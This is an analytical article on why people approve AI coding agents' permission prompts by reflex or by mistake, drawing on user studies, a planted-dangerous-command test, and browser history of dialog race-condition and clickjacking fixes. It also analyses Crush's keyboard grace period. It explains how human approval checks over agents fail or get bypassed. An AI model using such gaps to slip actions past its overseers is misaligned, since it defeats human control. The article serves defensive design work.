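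| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| With exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| With instruction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| With stated consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Nearly three quarters of the improvement came from giving people more information, before the stated consequence was added. The fair test of that statement is the difference between the last two interfaces. After adjustment for differences between participants and scenarios, the statement was associated with 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, but the 95 percent credible interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the true effect could be substantial or zero. For violations that depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with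 each of these interfaces.

However, a decision took about 17 seconds longer with the stated consequence than with the short description, which adds more than eight minutes over thirty prompts. The participants also knew that their task was to judge requests, and half of those requests were bad. Someone at work, who rarely sees a harmful request, would probably read less carefully. The prompt can't help a person who presses Enter before reading it, so the study is evidence about misreadings and poor decisions, not stray keys.

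A stated consequence can be wrong. Hossain and colleagues separately tested the software behind the statements on 120 cases that broke a restriction. It detected 107, missed seven and reported too little evidence to classify the other six. The volunteers saw only correct statements, so it is unknown whether they would have noticed an error or trusted the statement above the "Allow" button.

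## How do habits turn a decision into a reflex?

Even a clear prompt fails if the person answers before reading it. The first time a coding agent asks to run a command, the person has to read the request, work out what the command would do and find the right key. After fifty similar prompts, they can press that key out of habit without reading the request.

Through habituation, people stop paying attention to a prompt that looks the same every time and never contains bad news. They also practice the same sequence each time the prompt opens, pressing Enter and seeing the agent go back to work. This rewards the key press immediately, while reading the prompt brings no reward as long as it never changes the answer. Eventually, seeing the prompt may be enough to start the movement, which is how a capture error happens.

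At about four words per second, a common reading speed, a 20-word prompt takes five seconds to read. If the box alone triggers the key press, the person can approve the action in about a quarter of a second, their reaction time, before they could have finished reading the prompt.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) use dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, to explain how a decision becomes a reflex. People mostly make routine decisions with fast thinking and do not easily switch to slow thinking in the middle of a task. A dangerous request that follows thirty harmless ones requires that switch. They base their argument on earlier research and report no new experiment.

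An observer can mistake tiredness or trust for habituation. A tired person, however, would also neglect a prompt they had never seen, and someone who trusts the agent may have deliberately stopped reading prompts.

### Experiments from before coding agents

Researchers studied this problem in other dialogs long before agents existed. In *Trained to Accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell tested twelve versions of a consent request, with different wording and buttons, on about 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People agreed less often when the request was polite or the buttons made clear that the choice was voluntary. They agreed more readily the more the dialog resembled a software license agreement.

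Böhme and Köpsell suggested that license agreements had trained people to accept any similar dialog, since refusing an agreement usually means not getting the program. Their experiment varied the dialog and not people's past experience, so the training is an inference. If it is right, people can bring a habit they learned elsewhere to permission prompts, and may approve even the first prompt of the day by reflex.

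In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013) tried to make the important part of a dialog harder to ignore. In two of their three experiments, participants visited what looked like another company's website and saw what looked like a request from their operating system to install software. The dialog contained clues that the software might be harmful. Some versions only highlighted the important text, while others also temporarily blocked the risky choice. People who saw the blocking versions were less likely to ignore the clues than people who saw an ordinary dialog.

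The third experiment tested habit directly. Participants answered the same dialog repeatedly, with nothing useful in one of its fields, until that field began to show information they needed to answer correctly. They were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision with the blocking versions as with the ordinary dialog. Changing the content after a run of identical dialogs shows who is still reading, which counting approvals does not.

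In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson and colleagues (2015) studied habituation by repeatedly showing people security warnings while scanning their brains. Activity in areas that process vision dropped sharply at the second viewing and fell further after that. It dropped less for warnings that changed their appearance each time. A separate experiment that tracked mouse movements also showed less habituation to the changing warnings.

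The brain generally responds less to an image it has just processed, even when the person still recognizes it, so the rapid drop does not show that people had stopped reading by the second warning. The result also may not apply to someone approving a command in the middle of a job, because the participants were lying in a scanner.

### What developers say about their own approvals

Two studies from late 2026 asked developers about AI agents. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, published in October, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August. Nine worked in Sweden and the others in Brazil, China, the Netherlands and Australia. The researchers then based a survey on the interviews. It was completed by 115 people, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

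One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another described clicking through repeated prompts without looking at them closely. A third complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a tool meant to save time. One interviewee facing deadlines often approved requests in a rush to finish.

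In the survey, 33.6 percent said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6 percent said they approved requests by default. The first figure is a closer measure of habituation, although it could also reflect growing trust. Approving by default may be a deliberate policy, in which case the approvals are not accidental.

People's accounts of their own attention also depend on the question. When asked how they handled requests, 47.7 percent said they read them carefully, but 70.1 percent said they paid close attention to permissions when asked about attention more generally. Salerno and colleagues think the survey probably understates the share who had become less careful, because it relies on self-reports. This is plausible, since a person who approves without noticing has little to remember, but the survey can't test it.

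Most respondents said they were still careful with some requests. About 77 percent checked more closely when the agent asked to write, delete or gain wider privileges, and 63.6 percent when a request was unexpected. But this caution depends on noticing what the request is, and someone who approves by reflex when the box appears does so before seeing whether the command is `ls` or `rm`.

Salerno and colleagues interpret their interviews as suggesting that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure rather than a lasting preference, though they did not measure this. If a tool that learns from past answers treated fifty reflexive approvals as a preference, it would turn the habit into a rule.

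The November study, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents about how often they approved seven types of action without close review. The researchers recruited participants through social media, referrals and a paid research platform. They received 583 submissions and discarded almost two thirds as incomplete, duplicated, suspiciously fast or otherwise unreliable.

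Sixty-four percent of respondents said they often or very often approved at least one type of action without reviewing it closely. The share ranged from 21 percent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 percent for using the internet or connected services. Wu and colleagues do not count these approvals as errors, because skipping a close review can be reasonable when an action is familiar or carries little risk.

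Developers who reviewed code carefully did not seem much more careful about approving actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others. With about 100 people in each group, that gap could easily be chance. People may form different habits for the two tasks because code can still be inspected later, while a permission prompt interrupts other work and disappears once answered.

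Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who had not. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for how long and how often people had used agents. The survey was taken at one moment, so it can't show which came first or whether warnings make people careless. Developers who rely heavily on agents may both hear more such stories and have less time for each prompt.

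Wu and colleagues propose four hypotheses for later research. One is that people review requests less closely as they add up over a session. Another is that developers who watch the agent's output and interrupt it when necessary pay less attention to the approval prompts. If so, some of these developers may have moved their checking to a different point in the work, and their quick approvals would make them seem to supervise less than they do.

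### Approving more and commenting less

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used records of what reviewers did, so it didn't rely on their memories. It examined 11,429 reviews of code that agents had submitted to public software projects over about seven months. The reviews came from 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such submissions. The researchers split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier halves to 36.8 percent in the later ones.

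The submissions did not get smaller, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell during this period, so general leniency is an unlikely explanation. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments on specific lines, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their experience to 0.79 in the last. Those whose approvals rose most also tended to have the largest drop in comments.

Yu and colleagues think reflexive habituation fits this pattern best, though they acknowledge that they did not measure code quality and cannot rule out justified trust. Their case depends on treating comments as a sign of effort. But reviewers comment mainly when something is wrong, so better code would produce more approvals and fewer comments even if reviewers read every line as closely as before. Every agent in their comparison received updates during 2025, so the code may have improved.

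The timing also fits poorly with a reflex. The median wait between a submission and its review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because submissions sat in a queue. Nobody knows how long reviewers spent reading each submission. The study is therefore weak evidence about a key press that takes a fraction of a second, though it shows that people's standards, their effort or the code itself changed with experience.

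### What does a 97 percent approval rate mean?

Claude Code users approved 93 percent of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 percent according to its later article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Neither article states how many prompts or users its figure covers, over what period, or whether frequent users counted for more than others. The rise may therefore reflect a different way of counting, better proposals from newer models or less careful users.

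Anthropic concedes that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but says such a high approval rate suggests that many users are clicking through by reflex. The rate is weaker evidence of reflex than it seems. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, 98 harmless and two harmful. The table shows how four people might answer them.

| Person | Harmless approved (of 98) | Harmful approved (of 2) | Approval rate |
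|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything and judges perfectly | 98 | 0 | 98% |
| Reads everything, but refuses one harmless request by mistake | 97 | 0 | 97% |
| Approves everything by reflex | 98 | 2 | 100% |
| Approves by reflex, but refuses three harmless requests to change the agent's approach | 95 | 2 | 97% |

Two of these people approved 97 percent of requests, but one stopped both harmful requests and the other stopped neither. The perfect reader has a higher approval rate than either of them.

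The same point holds in general. Let *h* be the share of requests that are harmful, *a* the share of harmless requests that a person approves, and *m* the share of harmful requests that the person approves. The overall approval rate *A* is then

*A* = (1 − *h*)*a* + *hm*

If people approve 97 percent of all requests and 2 percent of requests are harmful, they could be approving anywhere from none to all of the harmful ones. Their approval rate for harmless requests would be about 99 percent if they approved no harmful ones and about 97 percent if they approved them all. So when harmful requests are rare, the overall approval rate mostly measures how people treat harmless ones.

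A high approval rate would be alarming if harmful requests were common. If ten requests in every 100 were harmful, a person who approved 97 would have approved at least seven of the ten. But Anthropic does not report how many of the approval requests its users saw were harmful, so we can't tell from the 97 percent rate whether users were careful or careless.

Anthropic also points out that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents, which shows that they are willing to say no. However, people have reasons to reject a plan that do not apply to a test command. A plan sets the direction of the work, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for a better one.

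The 97 percent approval rate also comes from a selected set of prompts. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts turned off. The rules remove prompts for many commands that users consider safe, which should lower the approval rate among the remaining prompts. Turning prompts off removes some of the least patient users from the count, which probably lowers the rate too. The figure is weak evidence of how either group would answer if the prompts came back.

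### Has anyone planted harmful requests?

A better test gives people requests that the researchers know to be harmful and counts how many they approve. Anthropic reports the largest such study in the same August article. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what it described as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no harm.

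Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6 percent, blocked the command. Early in a session, about 17 percent blocked it, but after 50 or more prompts, about 5 percent did. This is the most direct evidence so far that people catch fewer dangerous requests as they see more prompts.

Still, habit formed during the session explains only part of the failure. About 83 of every 100 testers approved the dangerous command early in the session, compared with about 95 later, so the session can account for at most about 12 of those 95 approvals. The testers may also have brought habits from their own work, not recognized the danger, or cared little about a computer that was not theirs.

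Even the blocking rate's decline from 17 to 5 percent could have happened without any change in people's attention. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. People who approve without reading get through prompts faster, so they may have been more common among the testers who reached their fiftieth prompt.

The company does not report how often the testers approved harmless prompts either. If they refused 13.6 percent of those too, their refusals would show no ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. This seems unlikely because users rarely refuse prompts in general, but the missing figure leaves a gap in the evidence. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because the article justifies replacing most prompts with the company's automatic classifier.

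Two smaller studies report both numbers. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers judged requests in four interfaces. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of the 18 actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them. One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action. The table compares that group with the volunteers who saw the shortest prompts in Hossain's study, and with Anthropic's testers.

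| Participants | Planted requests per person | Planted requests approved | Other requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| 34 people from outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 40.3% | 94.1% |
| 1,053 paid testers | 1 per session | 86.4% | not reported |

In the two smaller studies, people approved far more of the legitimate requests than of the planted ones, so they were not approving everything. Planted requests were common in those studies and rare in Anthropic's, where people missed them most often. Rarity may have made them easier to miss, because someone who has just refused two requests has a reason to read the third. But the studies also used different tasks, prompts and participants, so this comparison can't show that rarity was the cause.

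Yan's planted requests were also milder. They included calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people allowed, and posting publicly that the user was traveling, which seven allowed. Some participants may have read the request to call the airport, liked the idea and approved it deliberately.

The study also provides limited evidence about the effect of repetition. The 44 people in a second group saw ten prompts each instead of 18, because a model handled some actions automatically. They approved 46.1 percent of the planted requests, slightly more than the people who had to answer every prompt. Seeing fewer prompts did not make people more selective in this study, but the session lasted only about 11 minutes, too short to show the effect of a habit that takes weeks to form.

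### Telling a reflex from a bad decision

A person who approves a planted request may still have read it. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers with the shortest prompts typically took about 16 seconds per decision, far longer than a reflex. Most of them were presumably reading, but the short description did not contain what they needed to know.

People can also miss a problem when they check actively. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 participants overseeing work by AI agents. Those who missed a hidden defect ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed it. Participants were about equally confident on every task, although they found the defects much more often in some tasks than in others.

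Reports of real damage support the same conclusion. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports involving agents and users' files. In 31 of them, a person had approved a prompt that showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine but allows whatever the script contains, and rereading the prompt would not reveal what that is. Automatic approval played a part in 80 reports, including some of those 31. When an action ran without a prompt, a habit of answering prompts could not have directly caused the damage.

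Recording how long each prompt was open would help researchers tell reflexive approvals from misjudgments, as it would help them identify stray key presses. A user who approves a long command half a second after it appears can't have read it, whereas an approval after 20 seconds is more likely to be a misjudgment. A quick approval could still come from someone who had decided in advance to approve everything, so researchers would also have to ask people what they had intended. Anthropic's article does not report how quickly its testers answered.

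*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes "habituation testing", which would make such tests part of ordinary work. The system would occasionally show a reviewer a proposal with a serious error, record whether the reviewer caught it, and block the action. The paper also recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers reject or edit proposals.

It is hard to choose how often to plant an error. Frequent tests would give reviewers a reason to stay alert, so the results would overstate how careful they normally are. Rare tests disturb the habit less but produce results slowly. If one in every 100 prompts contained a planted error, a developer who answers 50 prompts a day would need 40 working days to see 20 planted errors.

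## How did web browsers deal with dialogs that appear while people type or click?

Web browsers had this timing problem more than twenty years ago, when a website could open a dialog asking to install software. Anyone who answered yes let the site run any code on their computer. In about 2002, Jesse Ruderman, a volunteer on the Mozilla project, pointed out that a site could trick someone into agreeing by opening the dialog just as they were about to click or press a key. Ruderman's report, *pop up XPInstall/security dialog when user is about to click*, is number 162020 in Mozilla's list of bugs. The developers kept it private while they looked for a fix.

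### The y in "only"

Ruderman (2004) described the attack in *Race conditions in security dialogs*, sent to a public security mailing list on July 7, 2004, once Mozilla had a fix. A web page shows the word "only" and asks visitors to type it to prove they are human. When they type the n, the page requests an installation and the browser opens its dialog. As they finish the word, the y triggers the dialog's keyboard shortcut for "Yes".

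At the typing speeds given earlier, an average typist presses the y about 480 ms after the n. The fastest tenth of typists take about 240 ms, which is close to the average reaction time, so they have almost no chance to stop. Ruderman makes the same point without numbers in the blog version of *Race conditions in security dialogs*, calling it ironic that advanced users are most at risk.

In another version, the page persuades someone to double-click the spot where "Yes" is about to appear. A game could also tell players to hold down a key to fire a weapon, then open the dialog while they are holding it.

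Other browsers had the same weakness. Ruderman tested Internet Explorer on himself by clicking repeatedly where the "Yes" button would appear and trying to stop as soon as he noticed the dialog. The browser still installed the software, even though he was expecting the dialog.

### Why Mozilla chose a delay

In his original report, Ruderman listed three possible fixes and said that all of them "suck". Daniel Veditz, who later wrote the fix, suggested opening the dialog in a random place, and another developer suggested a checkbox.

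| Remedy | How it would work | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Status bar message | The dialog opens only after the person clicks a message at the bottom of the window | It is unclear how to click the message with a keyboard |
| Delay | The "Install" button stays inactive for about a second after the dialog gets the focus | Timers can be a barrier for disabled people |
| Slower installation | Installing takes at least five seconds, so the person can still cancel | People may not realize they have approved anything |
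| Random position | The dialog opens in an unpredictable place | Some clicks still land on the button, and key presses reach it anywhere |
| Checkbox | The person ticks a box before pressing "Install" | A game played with Tab and Space can tick the box and press the button |

The developer who favored the checkbox argued that Mozilla should not reject a reasonable 80 percent solution for being incomplete, and thought a delay would annoy people more. Ruderman thought a delay would be more effective and less annoying. His stronger argument was that a delay blocks any input that comes too early, including key presses, while a random position only makes the mouse attack less reliable and a checkbox only adds a key press to the keyboard attack.

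In June 2004, Mozilla adopted a patch that kept the approval buttons in its install and security dialogs inactive for two seconds. An earlier draft of the patch also disabled "Cancel", until Ruderman objected that people should always be able to cancel. Firefox, then a new browser, already had a delay in its own install dialog, which Ruderman said was three seconds.

### Gaps in the delay

A delay protects people only if it runs while they can see the dialog. In *install delay should stop+reset when Software Installation dialog loses focus*, Ruderman described how a page could get around the delay. The page opens the install dialog, covers it with another window and waits for the countdown to finish. It then gets the person to double-click in the covering window. The first click closes that window, and the second lands on the "Install" button underneath, which is already active.

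Firefox 1.5 fixed this by stopping the countdown when the dialog lost focus and restarting it when focus returned. The new countdown counted in tenths of a second, because someone who came back to a dialog showing "2" might not realize it was counting again.

Other dialogs still had the problem. In 2007, lcamtuf reported it in the dialog for opening downloaded files (*file action dialog controls vulnerable to refocus race*). A developer found that the delay did restart there but lasted only 250 ms. Another developer called two seconds "painfully long". He thought 500 ms was enough for himself, but that one second was safer for people with slow reactions. Mozilla lengthened the delay in early 2008.

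Another flaw in the install dialog was that a second dialog could open with its button already active, as Chancel reported in *Mozilla Firefox for MAC* in December 2014. A Mozilla developer found that this happened if the person let the first countdown finish before canceling, apparently because Firefox reused the same dialog. The developer suggested resetting the countdown whenever someone pressed "Cancel", but Mozilla never made that change. It closed the report years later, after replacing the dialog.

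Two security advisories from January 26, 2016 concern similar faults. One, Mozilla's *Delay following click events in file download dialog too short* (2016), covers the download dialog on Apple computers. According to the underlying report, Chancel's *Download "open file" dialog delay is too quick*, the dialog waited only 250 ms after regaining focus before accepting clicks. This delay could block the second click of a fast double-click, but not that of a slow one. Firefox 44 raised the delay to 1,000 ms.

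The other advisory, Mozilla's *Missing delay following user click events in protocol handler dialog* (2016), describes a double-click that counted as two single clicks. The protocol handler dialog asks which program should open a certain kind of link. Without a delay, the second click could go to another dialog and run downloaded software.

Permission prompts, which ask whether a site may use the camera or the person's location, later needed the same repair. They had once closed whenever their window lost focus, so a page could not hide one and uncover it again. When Mozilla let them stay open, the delay before a person could respond had to restart each time the window became active. In *Add delay before an action can be taken on a persistent notification*, from 2017, a developer found that the delay had been restarting only by accident, and that an unrelated fix had stopped it from doing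 so. Two new lines of code made it restart again.

In June 2023, a researcher again got past the delay by opening a window over the prompt for 500 ms and then closing it. Mozilla recorded this as a new vulnerability, although Ruderman had described the method in 2004. The US government's vulnerability database (NVD) lists another error in how Firefox calculated the delay, *CVE-2024-0750*.

### A clock that failed

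Firefox records when a permission prompt appears and ignores any click made before a set delay has passed. In early 2013, Mozilla collected data on how long people took to click after a prompt appeared, to find out whether a 500 ms delay would block ordinary clicks.

In *What should we do about security.notification_enable_delay?*, the developer MattN reports that it was hard to click a prompt in under 200 ms, even deliberately. Yet more than half of the reports from an early test version of Firefox showed clicks that fast. Automated tests probably produced many of them. In the more widely used beta version, about 1.5 percent of clicks appeared to come within 50 ms. MattN suspected that Firefox sometimes failed to record when the prompt appeared. Mozilla switched the delay off in that beta in case it was blocking real clicks, and improved the timing for later versions.

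This complicates the earlier suggestion that agent developers count very fast approvals. Some would come from automated tests and faulty clocks, so developers would have to exclude these before treating the rest as stray key presses.

MattN also noticed that if the time was missing, the click would bypass the delay, and called this "good news" because no real clicks would fail. Ten years later, a missing time caused another vulnerability, in which a quick click could grant a permission (Mozilla, bug 1826116). A safer program would ignore an approving click whenever it cannot determine how long the prompt has been open.

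### Users who wanted the wait removed

The delay frustrated people who installed many extensions, and some set it to zero. Ruderman was surprised that they had not worked out its purpose and that they thought it was only there to make them read. One reader replied that countdowns are usually there to nag people for money or force them to read something, and that one line of explanation would have helped. Mozilla had added the countdown because the first version, an inactive button with no explanation, had confused people.

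By 2010, Firefox also asked people to click "Allow" in a bar at the top of the window before most sites could open the install dialog. Kelley, in *Remove redundant install delay (undo fix for Bug 162020)*, argued that this step made the dialog's delay "useless", since people were unlikely to click accidentally in two different places. A Mozilla developer answered that this might be true for people who use only a mouse, but not for those who use a touchscreen or combine the mouse with the keyboard. The developer added that Chrome had a delay too, hidden in an animation on Macs and in a slow-opening dialog on Windows. Kelley replied that hiding the delay was the point, because people object to a delay only if they notice it.

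Mozilla's add-ons team also wanted to remove the countdown. In *Remove countdown from add-on install dialog*, they argued that the "Allow" step and the download time already protected people, and they challenged Ruderman to design a game that could still trick someone. The reply was that an attacker needed only one click and one press of Enter, and could hide the download time with a distraction.

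The best argument for keeping the delay was that a dialog without one inconveniences people and gives them almost no protection. Visitors to honest sites still have to answer it, and an attacker can get users to answer before they have read the question. Mozilla rejected the request but planned to cut the delay from two seconds to one, and by 2015 the default setting was 1,000 ms.

Ruderman had already begun to doubt the delay himself. In *Replace delay in security dialogs with something else*, written around the end of 2006, he pointed out that it works only if people are looking at the screen, and people new to typing look at the keyboard. A site could also ask visitors to copy a paragraph from a printed game manual, or fill the screen with so much movement that they miss the dialog. They may then still be typing when the delay ends, and the next key can approve the installation.

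He proposed requiring a key combination that people would not press by chance, such as Ctrl+Shift+E. This could replace the delay or let experienced users skip it. Another participant wanted to keep the delay but disguise it as a progress bar labeled "checking extension". Someone else asked why not just tell users the truth. Ruderman disliked the progress bar because it would distract people from the text they needed to read. Mozilla has never settled the matter, and the report is still open.

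His objection applies to any fixed delay. While working on Kunz's report, *PopupNotifications Clickjacking* (2023), a Firefox developer wrote that what matters is whether the person has seen the prompt. A colleague explained that operating systems do not provide reliable information about whether another window is covering the browser, let alone where the person is looking.

### How Firefox and Chrome protect prompts now

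Firefox has partly adopted the idea in Ruderman's 2004 post of showing a small icon and opening the dialog only if the person clicks it. According to Mozilla's *Upcoming notification permission changes in Firefox 72* (2019), a site that wants to send notifications can open its prompt only after the person has clicked or typed on the page. Otherwise, Firefox shows an icon in the address bar. Venkat's *Chrome for Android tests gesture-only permission prompts to block notification popups* (2026) reports that Google was testing a similar rule for both notification and location requests in January 2026.

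In a September 2025 copy of Mozilla's prompt code, a permission prompt takes keyboard focus only if the feature that opens it specifies this, so someone filling in a form can usually keep typing when a prompt appears. Pressing Escape normally triggers the prompt's secondary button, which typically refuses the request.

Firefox relies on a delay before a prompt's buttons work to prevent accidental mouse clicks. For permission prompts, the delay was 500 ms in late 2023, so a person clicking fast could still be clicking when it ended. In *PopupNotifications clickjacking by obscuring notification via full screen exit transition*, haxatron1 showed that a page could hide a prompt behind the switch out of full-screen mode while the person kept clicking. Since Firefox 121, each click during the delay extends it, so the button works only after a pause of about half a second, or about 2.5 seconds if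 the prompt opens during a full-screen switch.

One developer warned against going much further, because people who join several video meetings a day click "Allow" quickly and on purpose. The extension also meant that someone who kept clicking could lock themselves out of the prompt and be unable even to close it. A June 2026 copy of Mozilla's test code therefore limits the extension to 20 times the normal delay, or ten seconds if that delay is 500 ms. It also lets developers exempt a button such as "Cancel" from the delay.

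Chrome's protection was first meant to prevent accidents rather than attacks. Chromium's *Add double-click protection to bubbles*, a change to the open-source code behind Chrome, explains that a double-click could open a permission prompt and accept it before the person had time to read it. The code now ignores clicks for a short time after the prompt appears, and for longer if the person keeps clicking quickly. It also ignores repeated input from a held key (Chromium, input protection code). Chrome 141, from 2025, also treats separate key presses during the waiting time as possibly unintended, unless a dialog's developer exempts them (Chromium, same component).

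Chromium's *Security Considerations for Browser UI* advises developers not to preselect the accept button and, where possible, to require two clicks in different places. Where that isn't practical, it suggests a delay of about 500 ms for a small dialog and three seconds for a full-page warning. It also acknowledges that many parts of Chrome's interface still lack such protection.

Chrome's location prompt takes the keyboard focus on purpose, unlike most Firefox prompts. In a Chromium discussion of whether web pages should be able to trigger this focus change, a developer defended it because it lets people dismiss the prompt immediately with Escape. Keeping the focus on the page would protect people who are typing, but it would make the prompt harder to answer for people who rely on the keyboard.

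Veditz thought a button did not need to look disabled during the delay, because most people would never notice. But hiding the delay has not ended the complaints. In 2023, a Firefox developer investigating a button that seemed not to work traced the problem to the delay, and suggested in Mozilla's bug list that the buttons should look disabled.

### Hostile pages and agents

Browser makers were mainly defending against hostile websites, while the reports from Cursor and Claude Code users describe accidents. A hostile page can choose the word for the user to type, watch each key press and open the dialog just before the right letter. A coding agent opens its prompt when it happens to need permission, so most stray keys will be harmless. But someone using an agent may see dozens of prompts a day and may never visit a page like Ruderman's. Ruderman devised the attack himself and did not claim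 to have seen anyone use it. The bug reports since then mostly rely on test pages built by researchers, so they are good evidence that early input can approve a prompt, but not of how often it does.

A delay works the same way whether the bad timing is deliberate or not, and some agent tools now have a similar grace period. Browser fixes for hidden prompts are also relevant to agent tools. Some Claude Code users complained that a click meant only to bring the terminal to the front had approved an action. Firefox had a similar fault on Linux, where clicking "Allow" in an inactive window granted the permission before the delay could restart. Mozilla wanted the first click to leave the prompt unanswered and only a second click to approve it.

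The browser rule that a prompt can open only after a click is harder for AI agents to copy. A website can ask for the camera when someone presses its video-call button, while they are looking at the page and expecting the question. An agent often needs permission minutes after the person's last message, when they are busy with something else. It could show an icon and wait for a click, but its work would stop until the person noticed the icon.

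## How long should a new prompt ignore the keyboard?

An agent's prompt often has to open while the person is busy, but it can ignore the keyboard for a grace period after it opens. A period that is too short still lets through keys from people who haven't noticed the prompt, while one that is too long blocks keys from people who have already read it.

Charm, the company behind the terminal agent Crush, publishes the program's code, so anyone can work out which keys its prompt would accept.

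### The rule in Crush

Charm's *dialog.go*, the file that controls Crush's dialogs, sets two time limits. The prompt starts to accept keys once 200 ms have passed without a key press. Each key that it ignores restarts this quiet period. To stop that from going on forever, the prompt accepts keys 1,500 ms after it opened, whatever the person is doing. In simplified form, the rule is:

```
when the prompt opens:
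    opened = now
    last = now

when a key arrives:
    if now - opened < 1500 ms and now - last < 200 ms:
        last = now
        ignore the key
    else:
        pass the key to the prompt
```

The protection does not restart after it ends. If someone pauses for 200 ms mid-sentence and then resumes typing, every later key reaches the prompt.

Charm's *Friday patch*, the release note that announced the change, says Crush ignores keys for up to 350 ms. That figure matches neither limit and may come from an earlier draft. For someone who keeps typing quickly, the real limit is more than four times as long.

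*fix(permissions): ignore all keys briefly after dialog opens* adds the grace period to permission prompts and to the dialog for signing in to a model provider. Other dialogs accept keys immediately, which makes sense for a menu that the person has just opened. But a developer who adds a new dialog that can open by itself has to remember to request the grace period.

### Three people at the keyboard

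Suppose someone presses a key every 120 ms, about the speed of the fastest tenth of typists, and the prompt opens 50 ms after a key press. The next keys arrive 70, 190 and 310 ms after the prompt opens, and so on. Each comes only 120 ms after the one before, so Crush ignores it and restarts the quiet period. Crush ignores twelve keys, and the thirteenth, at 1,510 ms, reaches the prompt. Someone looking at the screen will have stopped typing long before then, but someone watching their fingers may not have.

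The rule protects a person much less if they press a key every 240 ms, which is close to the average. If the prompt again opens 50 ms after a key press, the next key arrives 190 ms after the prompt opens, and Crush ignores it. The following key gets through because it comes 240 ms later, when the quiet period is over. If the prompt opens less than 40 ms after a key press, even the first key gets through, because it arrives more than 200 ms after the prompt opens.

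Restarting the quiet period therefore has no effect for anyone whose key presses are more than 200 ms apart. For them, Crush has a fixed delay of 200 ms. That is shorter than the average reaction time of 231 ms, so the prompt may accept a key press before an average typist could stop typing.

Holding a key down can also defeat the rule. A computer usually waits briefly before repeating a held key. The settings vary, but suppose it waits 500 ms and then repeats the key every 33 ms. If the key is already repeating when the prompt opens, Crush ignores the repeats until the 1,500 ms limit and then accepts the next one. If the key is Enter, that repeat confirms the selected option.

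But if the person began holding the key just before the prompt opened, the first repeat arrives almost 500 ms later. Crush accepts it because no other input has arrived in the meantime. Crush's test of rapid input spaces the keys 40 ms apart, which resembles a key that is already repeating, so the test doesn't cover the initial wait.

### What ordinary text would do

In Crush, "a" allows the action, "s" allows it for the session and "d" denies it. Capitals work too. Enter confirms the selected option, and Escape denies.

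In ordinary English, about 8.2 percent of letters are "a", 6.3 percent are "s" and 4.3 percent are "d". If someone types on without noticing the prompt, the chance that an approving letter comes before a denying one is

(8.2 + 6.3) / (8.2 + 6.3 + 4.3) = 0.77

So about 77 of every 100 prompts answered this way would end in approval. For about a third of all these prompts, the answer would be "s", which gives permission for the rest of the session.

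This assumes that the letters arrive at random in those proportions and that the person types until one of them answers the prompt. Real text is less random, since words have a fixed spelling and the "a" in "and" always comes before the "d". Messages to a coding agent also contain file names and code, where the proportions may differ.

The estimate also leaves out Enter. The first option is selected when the prompt opens, and it is presumably "allow", since Crush's tests identify the second as "allow for session". A stray Enter would then approve the action. But "h" moves the selection back by one, wrapping from the first option to the last, which is presumably "deny", so a stray Enter shortly after an "h" could refuse the action instead.

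To estimate how often a stray letter would approve a prompt, suppose again that every sixth key press is a space. Each key press then has about a 12 percent chance of approving the prompt and a 4 percent chance of denying it. The table combines these chances with the typing speeds above and reaction times of 231 ms and 400 ms to give the number of accidental approvals per 100 prompts that open while someone is mid-sentence.

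| Time between keys | Reaction time | No grace period | Crush's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 ms | 231 ms | 22 | 0 |
| 120 ms | 400 ms | 33 | 0 |
| 240 ms | 231 ms | 12 | 2 |
| 240 ms | 400 ms | 19 | 10 |

The zeros are too optimistic, because nobody types at a perfectly even speed and a short hesitation is enough to end the protection. A more serious problem is that Crush's rule prevents only about half of the accidents for an average typist who reacts slowly (last row). A quiet period of 400 ms would bring all four results to zero, but would make everyone wait another 200 ms.

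### What the timer does not cover

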